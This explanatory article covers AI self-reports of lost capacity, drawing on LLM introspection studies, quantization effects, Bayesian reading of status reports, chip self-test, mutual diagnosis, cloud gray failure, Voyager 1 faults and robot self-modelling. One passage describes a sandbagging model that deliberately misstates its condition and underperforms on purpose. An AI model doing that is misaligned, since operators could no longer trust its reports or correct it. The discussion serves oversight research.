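# How AI systems report their own loss of capacity, and how operators can check the reports

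## Self-models, status reports and loss of capacity

An AI system can lose part of its capacity and keep working. A language model compressed to save memory still produces answers, and a robot with a stiff leg joint still takes steps, but both perform worse. This partial loss is called degradation. A status report is any statement by the system about its own condition or abilities, from a sensor reading to a sentence in a chat window. These reports draw on the system's self-model, which is the information it holds about its own makeup, condition and abilities and uses to predict or describe itself. Damage does not by itself update that information. For example, a robot whose controller stores the length of its leg will keep planning with the old length after the leg breaks.

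Take a language model that a company serves at 4-bit precision, which means that the company stores each of the model's learned numbers in 4 bits where the original used 16. A user asks whether the model is working normally, and the model answers yes. The exchange is invented, but Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, put closely related questions to four open models and found that the answers did not reliably follow the compression. (Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients fail to recognise their own impairments.)

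When a model answers "yes" to whether it has lost capacity, the answer combines three questions: whether anything changed, what changed, and how much ability remains. A system can answer any one of them correctly without being able to answer the other two. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the first two by pointing out that "my current state is unusual" is a weaker claim than "my activations were intervened on", since a strange question can also put a model into an unusual state. A model can also give its bit-width correctly because someone wrote it into the prompt, yet have no information about how much the compression reduces its arithmetic ability. A model that accurately forecasts its success rate on a set of tasks has answered the third question, even if it has no record of having once done better. Verbs such as "notice" and "know" imply nothing about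 experience here; a model notices a change if its reports depend on the change.

### The parts of a language model that can degrade

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives with its weights, which are numbers learned in training, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, so damage to them affects every conversation. The numbers that pass through the layers, called activations, are new for every input, so a disturbance to them may be gone by the next request. Operators can also remove whole layers to make a model smaller.

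Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while four bits can represent only 16. Quantization, the compression in the opening example, rounds each weight in a group to the nearest available level. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, sixteen levels lie 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. Going from 16 bits to four shrinks a model with 32 billion weights from about 64 gigabytes to a little over 16. Simple rounding does not account for what the weights do, so methods such as GPTQ and AWQ first run sample text through the model and use the result to limit the damage.

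After the last layer the model has a score z for each possible token, and the serving software draws one token at random according to the probabilities

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

T is the sampling temperature. For two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one comes up 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. A high temperature thus makes text more varied and error-prone even when the weights are undamaged.

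The context window is all the text that a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes how accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. A larger window therefore does not guarantee that the model will use its contents better. Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. A lower setting saves time and money but can reduce accuracy on hard problems.

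These parts differ in whether the model can read about them, since its only input is tokens. The contents of the context window are already tokens, and an operator can state the reasoning effort there. Weight precision, a missing layer and the sampling temperature aren't in the text unless someone adds them, so the model could otherwise detect them only through their effects on the computation.

### Four sources of a status report

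Suppose now that the 4-bit model writes "I am running at reduced capacity". Four different histories can lie behind the sentence.

A model's status report may come from telemetry, meaning instruments separate from the model's own reasoning. For two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic writes the total budget of 200,000 tokens into every request and adds an updated count after each tool call (each use of an outside program). When Sonnet 4.5 reports 165,000 tokens left, it is copying a number, so the report is as accurate as the counter. No other Claude model receives these counts, so the same report from one of them would be an estimate unless the operator had supplied a budget another way. OpenAI documents a similar arrangement for its open gpt-oss models. A line in their system message (the block of general information at the start of a conversation) sets the reasoning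 effort to low, medium or high, so the model reads its setting from the same line that controls it. Numerical precision can't be set this way. An operator who writes "you run at 16 bits" into the prompt of a 4-bit model changes what the model is likely to report but doesn't change its weights.

A system's report about itself may also be based on its own outputs. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then to judge from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and judged "low". At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and judged "high". Both answers were right, and the temperature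 caused them through its effect on the text. A 4-bit model reasons in the same way when it finds three arithmetic slips in its last answer and concludes that something is wrong.

A third possibility is that the damage leaves a pattern in the activations, an internal trace, and that the model turns this trace into a statement without relying on a counter or a bad answer. Turning the trace into a statement is called the readout, and it can fail even when the trace is clear. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) claims that this route exists for at least some disturbances. Lindsey inserted patterns into the activations of Claude models, and the models sometimes reported them correctly.

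The sentence may instead come from training text about AI systems and people. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe how it had written a poem, its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The training text contains many such statements by human writers about their drafts. It presumably also contains many descriptions of failing computers, in fiction and in service notices, so a model can easily produce a line about reduced capacity when nothing is wrong.

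An operator should treat the four cases differently. If the sentence repeats telemetry, the operator should check the instrument. If the model inferred it from its own answers, the operator can give the same answers to an undamaged model, whose assessment is probably better because the damage may have impaired the first model's judgment as well as its answers. A sentence that comes from training text carries no information about the model's current condition. Only a report from internal states could warn, before the first bad answer appears, of damage that no instrument covers, which is why so much research tries to show that such reports exist.

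Operators can find the source of the sentence, which its wording does not reveal, by changing one possible source at a time and holding the others fixed. If the 16-bit version of the model gives the same reply to the same prompt as often as the compressed version does, the compression did not cause it. If the reply disappears when the operator deletes a line of telemetry, that line caused it. If another model produces the same verdict equally often from the transcript alone, the transcript was enough to cause it.

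### Operational state and capability

A claim about capability, such as "I will get about two thirds of these questions right", does not follow from a claim about operational state, such as "I am a 4-bit model". Izawa and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, before and after three kinds of 4-bit compression. The original scored 69.1. The score fell by 1.3 points with GPTQ, 2.5 with AWQ and 43.3 with plain rounding, yet "4-bit model" is an accurate description of all three versions. A model can also lose more at a higher bit count. Gemma-3-27B lost 18.8 points at 8 bits with AWQ, and only 2.8 at 4 bits with GPTQ.

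Capability also depends on the task. The Qwen3-32B version that lost 43.3 points on MMLU-Pro under plain rounding lost only 3.9 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Part of the difference may come from answers in a form that the scoring could not use, but we can't tell from the scores alone. Either way, an operator can't decide what to withhold from the model based on a report of "reduced capacity" that doesn't name a task. The "yes" in the opening example could also be a fair answer under GPTQ, if the user wanted to know whether the model was still fit for use, but badly misleading under plain rounding.

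It can be unclear what "I" refers to in a status report. *Missing the Subject*, by the philosopher Zakharova, draws on Jonathan Birch's work to argue that no single local copy of a model handles a whole conversation, since successive turns may run in different data centres. Zakharova uses this point against the idea that a language model has the lasting self that introspection requires. It also means that if a faulty chip spoils one answer and a sound machine handles the next turn, "I am working normally" can be true of the second machine but useless to a user asking about the earlier answer. To be useful, a status report has to name the request or machine it covers.

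A false status report may be an honest error or a deliberate misstatement. In an honest error, the system lacks the relevant information, or has a trace of it that never reaches the report. In a deliberate misstatement, the system could report the information it has but reports something else because that serves some goal. A model that is sandbagging, or performing below its ability on purpose, might do this. A false "yes" looks the same in both cases. Better telemetry or a better readout can fix an honest error, but neither removes a motive to misreport.

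### Introspective reports and privileged access

An introspective report is caused by the internal state it describes and does not merely repeat text about systems of that kind. Lindsey sets out four criteria for such a report. It must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but fails the second criterion, because it learned the phrase in training. The state must also influence the report internally, which rules out a model that infers from its own odd replies that a user has manipulated it. Finally, the model must represent the state as a state before putting it into words. In Lindsey's example of a model that fails this criterion, an experimenter stimulates the model's tendency to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model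 begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love", without having first registered anything about itself.

Comșa and Shanahan use a less strict definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and causally linked to the internal state. They allow the causal chain to run through the model's own text, so the elephant sentences qualify. Those sentences fail Lindsey's third criterion, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) follows Lindsey in excluding any inference from anomalies in earlier outputs. The stricter definition is more useful for fault reports because it separates information only the model could supply from what anyone could work out from the transcript.

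Lindsey's fourth criterion matters less to an operator. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could reliably detect interventions without monitoring anything in the sense philosophers mean. It might still work well as an alarm, provided that unusual inputs did not also trigger it.

Privileged access is a system's ability to predict itself better than an outside observer with the same public evidence could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which other people can only infer from a person's face, words or bodily measurements. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case without privileged access, in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when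 they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. The paper's definition of introspection also requires the system's process to be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

They then repeated the elephant test on two GPT-4 models and two Gemini 2 models, at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. This time the prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or simply a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, each model judged its own sentences and those of the other three. The models were no more accurate than chance on either set, and no more accurate on their own sentences than on the others.

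Other experiments support privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in certain ways), though performance did not carry over easily from task to task. These positive results concern what a model will say. The negative result on sampling temperature is a closer guide to reports of degradation, because temperature, like weight precision, is a setting of the underlying system, although those experiments date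 from June 2025.

### Calibration and discrimination

AI systems often report their remaining ability as probabilities of success, which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail, with higher probabilities going to the successes. A common score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

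If a degraded model solves 60 tasks out of 100 and states a 60% chance of success for every task, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its discrimination is 0.5 because the forecasts give no hint of which tasks will fail. If it instead states 90% for each of the 60 tasks it goes on to solve and 70% for each of the other 40, its discrimination is 1, but its average forecast is 82%, which is 22 percentage points too high. The uniform forecasts would help an operator decide whether to keep the model in service, while the varied ones would help in choosing which tasks to send elsewhere, once the operator had learned that the model fails the tasks it rates at 70%.

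Degradation can worsen a model's calibration without changing its discrimination. Suppose a model solved 80 out of 100 tasks before compression and forecast an 80% chance of success on each. If it solves 60 afterwards with the same forecasts, it is overconfident by 20 points, but its discrimination stays at 0.5. Similarly, a model that ranked tasks well before compression may still rank them well afterwards but set every forecast too high.

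Good forecasts do not establish that a model is introspecting. Singh and colleagues note, drawing on research on human metacognition, that confidence can track accuracy based on the task alone. Any observer can see that a twelve-digit multiplication is harder than a two-digit one, so a model can lower its forecast for the longer problem without any information about its own condition.

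## What a status report proves when the reporter may be faulty

A sentence such as "I am degraded" is evidence about a system in the way that a positive test is evidence about a patient. Its worth depends on how often degraded systems produce it and how often healthy ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines those two rates with the share of systems that are degraded to begin with. If D stands for "the system is degraded" and R for the report, then

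P(D | R) = P(R | D) P(D) / [P(R | D) P(D) + P(R | not D) P(not D)],

where P(D | R) is the probability of degradation given the report.

Suppose an operator asks 1,000 systems, 5% of which are degraded, about their condition. A degraded system reports that it is degraded 60% of the time, and a healthy one wrongly reports the same 10% of the time. The 50 degraded systems then produce 30 correct reports, and the 950 healthy ones produce 95 false alarms, so only 30 of the 125 reports of degradation (24%) come from degraded systems. Of the 875 systems that report being fine, 20 (2.3%) are degraded.

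A report of degradation makes it almost five times as likely that the system is degraded, but three out of four such reports are wrong. Only 2.3% of the systems that answer "I am fine" are degraded, mostly because 95% of all the systems are healthy. Of the 50 degraded systems, 20 give that answer.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of degradation start at 1 to 19, and "I am degraded" multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 60/10, or 6, which gives 6 to 19. For "I am fine" the ratio is 40/90, or about 0.44. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. The ratio doesn't depend on the starting odds, so an operator can reuse it when they change. If a power surge has damaged half the machines in a building, "I am degraded" from one of them means an 86% chance of damage, and "I am fine" still leaves a 31% chance.

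### When the damage reaches the reporter

The calculation above treats the 60% reporting rate as fixed. But a system usually produces its status report with some of the same parts that do its other work, and damage to those parts can make it report damage less often. The table changes only how often a degraded system reports its condition, and keeps the 5% starting share and the 10% false-alarm rate.

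| Degraded systems that report it | Chance of degradation after "I am degraded" | Chance of degradation after "I am fine" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 5.4% |

At 10%, healthy and damaged systems give each answer equally often, so the answer doesn't help an operator tell them apart. Below 10%, damage makes a system less likely to report a problem, so a reported problem is evidence that the system is healthy.

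An average can hide this effect. Suppose that 40 of the 50 degraded systems have mild damage and report it 70% of the time, while the other 10 have severe damage and report it only 20% of the time. Together they still produce 30 correct reports, so the overall rate is 60% and the operator's figures of 24% and 2.3% don't change. But 8 of the 10 severely damaged systems answer "I am fine". That answer lowers the chance that a system has severe damage only from 1% to 8 in 875, or 0.9%, so the operator learns almost nothing from it about the damage that matters most.

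An operator can measure the 60% only on systems already known to be degraded. In practice, this means damaging some copies on purpose and questioning them along with undamaged ones. This is easy with language models, because anyone who has a model's weights can compress them. The rate may not hold for other kinds of damage. For example, a model may reliably report a shortened context window because a counter in its prompt shows the length, but never report lost precision.

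Asking the same system again doesn't help much either, because whatever distorted the first answer is still there, so the second is rarely independent of it. If a second source had the same error rates but independent errors, two reports of degradation would multiply the odds by 36 and bring the probability to 65%. The operator therefore needs evidence that reaches them by a route the damage doesn't affect.

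### Known answers and expected values

Engineers faced this problem in conventional machines long before machines could answer questions. One of their solutions, built-in self-test, gives the machine a task whose answer the designers already know instead of asking whether it works. In a chip, a small test circuit feeds a fixed sequence of inputs to the logic and condenses the outputs into a short number called a signature. The designers use simulation to find the signature a working chip should produce, and a comparator on the chip checks for a match. With a 16-bit signature, a wrong set of outputs has roughly a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching by accident. In a simpler test for memory, the processor writes a known pattern into every cell, reads it back, and repeats the test with the opposite pattern, which exposes any cell stuck at 0 or 1.

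A good self-test has a much higher likelihood ratio than the reports in the example. If it catches 95% of degraded systems and fails only 0.1% of healthy ones, a failed test raises the probability of degradation from 5% to 98%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.3%. These figures apply only to faults the test checks for, so a chip can pass every arithmetic test and still overheat under a full load.

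A hardware fault can leave the comparator's output stuck at "pass". Designers check for this by feeding it a wrong signature and confirming that it reports a failure. They can also have the chip send the signature itself to a second machine, which chooses a new starting value for each test so that an old stored answer won't match. To handle a processor that stops altogether, they use a watchdog timer, a separate timer that restarts the processor unless a signal arrives at set intervals.

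Self-tests usually interrupt normal work, and they can't cover conditions that arise only in use. Model-based fault detection works while the machine runs. A mathematical model of the healthy machine takes the same commands as the real one and predicts what each sensor should read. The difference between the expected and the measured value is the residual,

r(t) = expected value(t) − measured value(t),

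and the monitor raises an alarm when the size of r exceeds a threshold.

A motor might be expected to turn at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) at a given voltage and load. When the motor is healthy, sensor noise scatters the residual, the difference between measured and expected speed, around zero with a standard deviation of 40 rpm. If the noise is normally distributed, a threshold of three standard deviations, or 120 rpm, triggers a false alarm on 0.27% of readings. At one reading a second, that is about 233 false alarms a day. The threshold is also poor at detecting a worn bearing that slows the motor by 80 rpm, since only 16% of readings would cross it.

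Averaging helps with both problems. If the noise in successive readings is independent, the mean of 16 readings has a standard deviation of 10. The monitor can then use a threshold of 50, which gives about one false alarm a year and detects the worn bearing in more than 99% of averages. Averaging adds a delay of 16 seconds, which is fine for a bearing but too long for an aircraft's control surface.

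A large residual shows that the model and the measurement disagree, but the fault could lie in the motor, the speed sensor or the model. Engineers separate these cases by computing several residuals that respond differently to each fault. A dragging bearing slows the motor and makes it draw more current than expected, whereas a faulty speed sensor leaves the current normal. One residual can therefore establish that something changed, and a pattern of residuals can identify what changed. Estimating how much the machine can still do takes a further calculation, for which some robots update the model of their own body.

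### Units that test one another

Both methods assume that the part making the comparison is reliable. A large computer may have no such part, only many units of the same kind, any of which could fail. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) worked out what can be learned from having such units test one another in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*. Their 1967 journal version gave the field its standard model, known by their initials as the PMC model.

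Each test in the model has a tester, a tested unit and a verdict of "fine" or "faulty". A healthy tester always gives the right verdict. A faulty tester may give either verdict, whatever the condition of the unit it tests. An engineer sees all the verdicts but doesn't know which testers to believe. The engineer has to work out which units are faulty, assuming that at most t are.

The smallest useful case is a ring of three units in which A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, with at most one fault. The possible verdicts are these:

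| Faulty unit | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fine | fine | fine |
| A | fine or faulty | fine | faulty |
| B | faulty | fine or faulty | fine |
| C | fine | faulty | fine or faulty |

Suppose A is the faulty unit. C gives the verdict "faulty" on A, and B gives "fine" on C, but A's verdict on B could be either. If A gives "faulty", the engineer has "faulty" verdicts on both A and B. If B were the only faulty unit, C would be healthy and would have given "fine" on A. If C were the only faulty unit, B would have given "faulty" on C, so the faulty unit must be A. No set of verdicts appears in two rows of the table, so the engineer can always identify the faulty unit without knowing in advance which tester to trust.

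The ring is reliable only if no more than one unit is faulty. If A and B are both faulty, A may report B as fine, B may report C as faulty, and C will correctly report A as faulty. Those verdicts match the last row, so the engineer would remove C, the only sound unit. If all three are faulty, they may all report one another as fine. Preparata and colleagues point out that if every verdict in a closed loop is "fine", the units in it are either all healthy or all faulty.

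When units test one another and up to t may be faulty, identifying all the faulty ones at once provably requires at least 2t + 1 units. Suppose there are four units and two are faulty. If A and B are the faulty pair, they may report that they are healthy and that C and D are faulty, while C and D report the opposite. The reports would be the same if C and D were the faulty pair, so they can't show which pair is faulty. A fifth unit resolves the ambiguity because the healthy units are then in the majority.

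Each unit must also have at least t testers. If a unit has fewer, all of its testers could be faulty, and their verdicts would then prove nothing about it, because the total number of faulty units would stay within the limit whether or not the unit itself was faulty. Hakimi and Amin (1974) showed in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that these two conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other. The ring of three meets them for one fault.

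Locating up to six faults at once among 14 units requires six testers for each unit, or 84 tests in all. Preparata and colleagues describe a design for the same 14 units that needs only 24 tests if the operator can replace parts one at a time. It always identifies at least one faulty unit, which the operator replaces before testing again. A plain ring of five units can handle two faults this way, though it can't locate both at once.

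A lone unit cannot certify itself, because diagnosing even one possible fault takes at least three units. A healthy unit reports that it is "fine", but a faulty one may do the same. A report of "faulty" is more informative. In the PMC model a healthy unit never reports itself as faulty, so either the unit's work or its self-test must be defective. Real systems do raise false alarms, which is why "I am degraded" reached only 24% in the earlier example. A second unit isn't enough either. If each unit reports the other as faulty, the engineer knows that at least one is faulty but can't tell which.

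The result is hard to apply to language models. An operator could have three copies of a model check one another's answers, but if they all load the same badly compressed weights, all three are faulty and the ring can't detect it. Useful testers don't share the suspected fault, such as the uncompressed model or a different model. Even a sound language model sometimes marks a right answer wrong, whereas the PMC model assumes that healthy testers never err. Operators would therefore need repeated tests and statistics rather than a single verdict.

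### Gray failure

In the PMC model, a unit is either healthy or faulty, and a healthy tester can tell the difference. In cloud computing, the tester misses many faults because it checks the wrong thing. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) describe such faults in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and say these faults are behind most of the cloud incidents they have dealt with. They define a gray failure as one in which at least one user (a person or another program) observes that a system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor observes that it is healthy.

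| | Users find the system healthy | Users find the system failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports healthy** | No failure, or a fault still too small to matter | Gray failure |
| **Monitor reports failing** | Early warning or false alarm | Open failure, and repair begins |

The simplest case is a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The part of the program that handles requests can get stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working. The heartbeats then correctly show that the program is running, but the monitor records it as healthy even though customers get no service.

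In one type of incident, a fault such as a driver bug cut off virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) from the outside network. Their heartbeats still reached the monitor because they went through a program on the same physical host, over a local connection that still worked. The monitor therefore detected no problem, and nobody responded until a customer complained. Huang and colleagues suggest reading the network counters inside the virtual machine, which dropped soon after the problem began.

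A wrong status report can also turn a small fault into a large one. A storage server in Azure was running out of capacity, but a bug in how it reported its resources hid this from the manager that assigned data to servers. The manager kept sending it data until the server crashed. The server rebooted, which looked like a recovery, and the manager sent it more. After several rounds of this, a failure detector took the server out of service. Its load moved to the remaining servers, and more of those ran short of capacity in turn, causing a cascading failure across the storage system.

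Spare parts don't necessarily help, because the usual remedy of switching to a spare begins only when the monitor notices a failure. Data centres connect their servers through many interchangeable core switches, so traffic can go around one that stops. It doesn't go around one that silently drops some of the packets. If a request goes out to m servers by randomly chosen routes through n switches, the chance that it passes through a particular switch is

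1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m.

With 10 switches and 50 servers, that is 99.5%, so one bad switch can delay nearly every request. Adding switches increases the chance that at least one is bad.

Gray failures often start as faults too small to notice and end in a crash that the monitor detects. A memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it, typically develops this way. In the storage incident, the virtual machines began recording errors some time before the storage service detected a problem. An operator who had compared the two records could have stepped in between those points.

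Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several aspects of health instead of only whether a part is up, sending test traffic that resembles real use, and pooling observations from many components. They also warn that frequent test traffic can overload a system that is already impaired. Huang later presented Panorama, a tool that analyses a system's code and turns its components into observers that can record one another's failures. *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024), a conference talk with several case studies from Azure, still describes such subtle faults as the usual cause of major cloud outages.

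A language model that answers promptly and fluently can pass a check on response time while its answers get worse, so the check misses a problem that affects the user. Asking the model whether it is working adds a second check, but this can reveal the problem only if the model's reply depends on the quality of its work.

### Two faults on Voyager 1

Voyager 1, a NASA probe launched in 1977, is so far away that its engineers can check its condition only by radio. In 2022 the probe sent incorrect status data about a system that was working. In 2023 the computer that packages all its status data failed.

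The 2022 case concerned the attitude articulation and control system, which keeps the probe's main antenna pointed at Earth. In May, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the probe, reported that some of the system's readouts looked random and others matched no state the system could be in (*Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data*, 2022). Read literally, the readouts suggested a serious breakdown in the system.

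Other evidence contradicted the readouts. The radio signal would have weakened if the antenna had drifted, but it had stayed strong. The probe was still carrying out commands and returning science data, and the problem had not triggered the onboard fault protection, which shuts down all but essential operations in an emergency. None of this evidence depended on the suspect readouts. It also helped that the readouts were absurd, because the engineers would have had no reason to investigate if the fault had replaced them with normal values from an earlier day.

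By August the team had found the cause. JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA's Voyager 1* (2022) explains that the attitude system had begun sending its data through an onboard computer that had stopped working years before, and that computer corrupted the data. The team commanded the system to use the right computer again, and the readouts returned to normal. JPL thought a faulty command from another computer had probably caused the switch. The garbled data therefore indicated a real fault, but probably one outside the attitude system, which the data described.

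In the next fault, on 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending any readable data. Its radio signal still arrived, but it carried a repeating pattern of ones and zeros, according to NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* (2023). The probe still received and executed commands. After ruling out other explanations, the team traced the fault to the flight data subsystem, the computer that collects science and status data and packages them for transmission. They tried restarting it in December, without success.

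This computer packages its own status data along with every other part's, so a fault in it hides the state of them all. The engineers needed output that didn't depend on the broken step. On 1 March 2024 they sent a command they called a "poke", which prompted the computer to try different sequences in its software in case one of them bypassed the damage. Signals took 22.5 hours to travel each way, so the result reached Earth on 3 March. One section of the data stream had changed, though it still wasn't in the normal format. An engineer with the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas, decoded it, and by 10 March the team had identified it as a readout of the computer's entire memory, including its program code and the current values of its variables (NASA, 2024).

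The team also had a readout from before the fault, so they could compare the two. This works like a self-test with a known answer, except that the reference copy and the comparison were on Earth, where the fault couldn't affect them. The computer only sent a copy of its memory and didn't assess its own condition. NASA (2024) reported in April that the readout showed about 3% of the memory was corrupt. The engineers traced the loss to a single chip that held part of the program, but they couldn't establish why it had failed. An energetic particle may have hit it, or it may have worn out after 46 years.

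Nobody could repair the chip, so the engineers had to move the lost code elsewhere in the computer's memory. No free space was large enough to hold all of it, so they divided the code into sections, adjusted the sections to keep them working together, and corrected every reference to the old locations. They started with the code that packages status data, which they moved on 18 April. Two days later they could read the probe's health for the first time in five months. On 19 May they sent the command to resume returning science data, and two of the four working instruments did so at once. All four were returning usable data by 13 June, according to JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024), although the engineers still had to synchronise the clocks in the three onboard computers.

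Voyager 1's data stopped again on 14 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* (2026) reports that an antenna in Australia was still receiving the probe's carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries its data. Engineers can infer from the carrier alone that the probe's antenna points at Earth and that its transmitter works. NASA suspects a fault in the computer that formats the data. A reply to any command now takes two days.

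## How robots re-estimate their abilities after damage

Voyager 1's engineers found its fault by comparing its memory with an older copy on Earth. A robot can make a similar comparison without outside help by checking its actual movements against those its self-model predicts. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape this way, and did so again after losing part of a leg.

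### Working out what body is left

The robot had eight motorised joints. A sensor in each joint confirmed that the joint had reached the commanded angle, and two tilt sensors measured how the main body leaned. Only the tilt readings went into the self-model. Nobody told the robot how its parts were connected, so a candidate self-model could be any flat arrangement of eight limbs, in chains or branches. The robot then went through this loop:

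1. It makes an arbitrary movement and records the tilt.
2. A search program produces 15 candidate bodies that, in simulation, roughly reproduce the tilt recorded for every movement so far.
3. The program tries possible movements on the candidates and picks the one for which their predictions differ most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program returns to step 2 with one more result.
5. After 16 cycles, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a way to make it travel forward. The real robot then uses that gait.

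Step 3 selects movements that help distinguish between the candidate self-models. Suppose one has a full-length right leg and another has a half-length one. If both predict a lean of 3 degrees when the robot lifts its left leg, that movement can't show which is more accurate. If they predict 12 and 2 degrees when it pushes down with the right leg, the measured tilt will be strong evidence against at least one. According to Bongard and colleagues, recovery by physical trial and error, without a self-model, takes hundreds or thousands of tests.

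The researchers compared the loop with two versions that moved at random, running each version 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times on the damaged one. All three used 16 movements and a similar amount of computing.

| | Random movements first, then modelling | Random movements alternating with modelling | Movements chosen for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact robot: correct body plan found | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
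| Intact robot: mean model error | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Damaged robot: mean error in the length of the broken leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The remaining part of the broken leg was 9.7 cm long, so the best version's average error of 2.17 cm was about 22% of that length. The best version also got the intact body plan wrong in 17 of 30 runs. The robot could not tell directly which runs those were, but it could use disagreement among the 15 candidates as an indirect sign. The true error tended to be larger when the candidates disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.425 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The researchers used this disagreement to choose the self-model that all the damaged runs started from. The 2.17 cm figure therefore measures how well the robot revised a good self-model, which is easier than building one from nothing.

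To test the intact robot's self-model, the experimenters used it to plan 30 gaits and ran them on the real machine. The robot generally moved forward, though not by the predicted distances, while 30 random movement patterns showed no such trend. After the damage, the robot planned a new gait and kept moving forward. The article illustrates that gait with an example and a film but doesn't compare distances, so it gives stronger evidence that the robot identified what had changed than of how much ability it recovered. The article also doesn't show how reliably the robot notices damage, because the published figures cover only what happens after unexpected sensor readings or an outside signal restart the loop.

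### Self-modelling since 2025

Exploratory movements can further harm a damaged robot. The method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) therefore has the robot keep walking with its normal gait while a sensor records its motion. A program compares the recording with simulations of probable kinds of damage to find which limbs are lost or faulty. It identified damage correctly from walks over slopes, sand and rocky ground, even though rough ground also disturbs a healthy robot's gait.

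Other recent work builds the self-model from camera images. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) represents the robot's body as many small, soft-edged blobs in space. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that can pick out its own body when the camera shows several, by finding the one that moves when it issues a command. The robot then builds a three-dimensional model of that body and uses it to reach for things and plan around obstacles.

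A robot can also search directly for movements that still work, without using a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) calls this control adaptation and notes that it often relies on the damaged robot moving much as the healthy one did in simulation. Self-modelling can handle far larger changes but needs more data.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) describes a method that uses a one-sentence status report on damage to adjust a vehicle's self-model, the program that predicts how it will move. The experiment used a simulated full-size vehicle with punctured tyres, broken axles, or mixed damage from a drop of 5 to 15 metres. The reports came from the simulator's record of which parts were broken, so the vehicle didn't have to diagnose the damage. A real vehicle would first need a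 correct description from its sensors or a mechanic.

### From the body to the task

A robot can find out whether it can still do a task by simulating the whole task with its current self-model and measuring how often the result is acceptable. These simulations are slow, so the robot has to decide when a new one is worth running.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes an algorithm for re-estimating a robot's abilities during a task, called Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA). Before starting, the robot runs the task many times in a world model, a simulation of itself and its surroundings. It reports its confidence in reaching an acceptable outcome and stores what it expects to observe at each moment. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction. If an observation is too surprising,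 the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present state and issues a new report.

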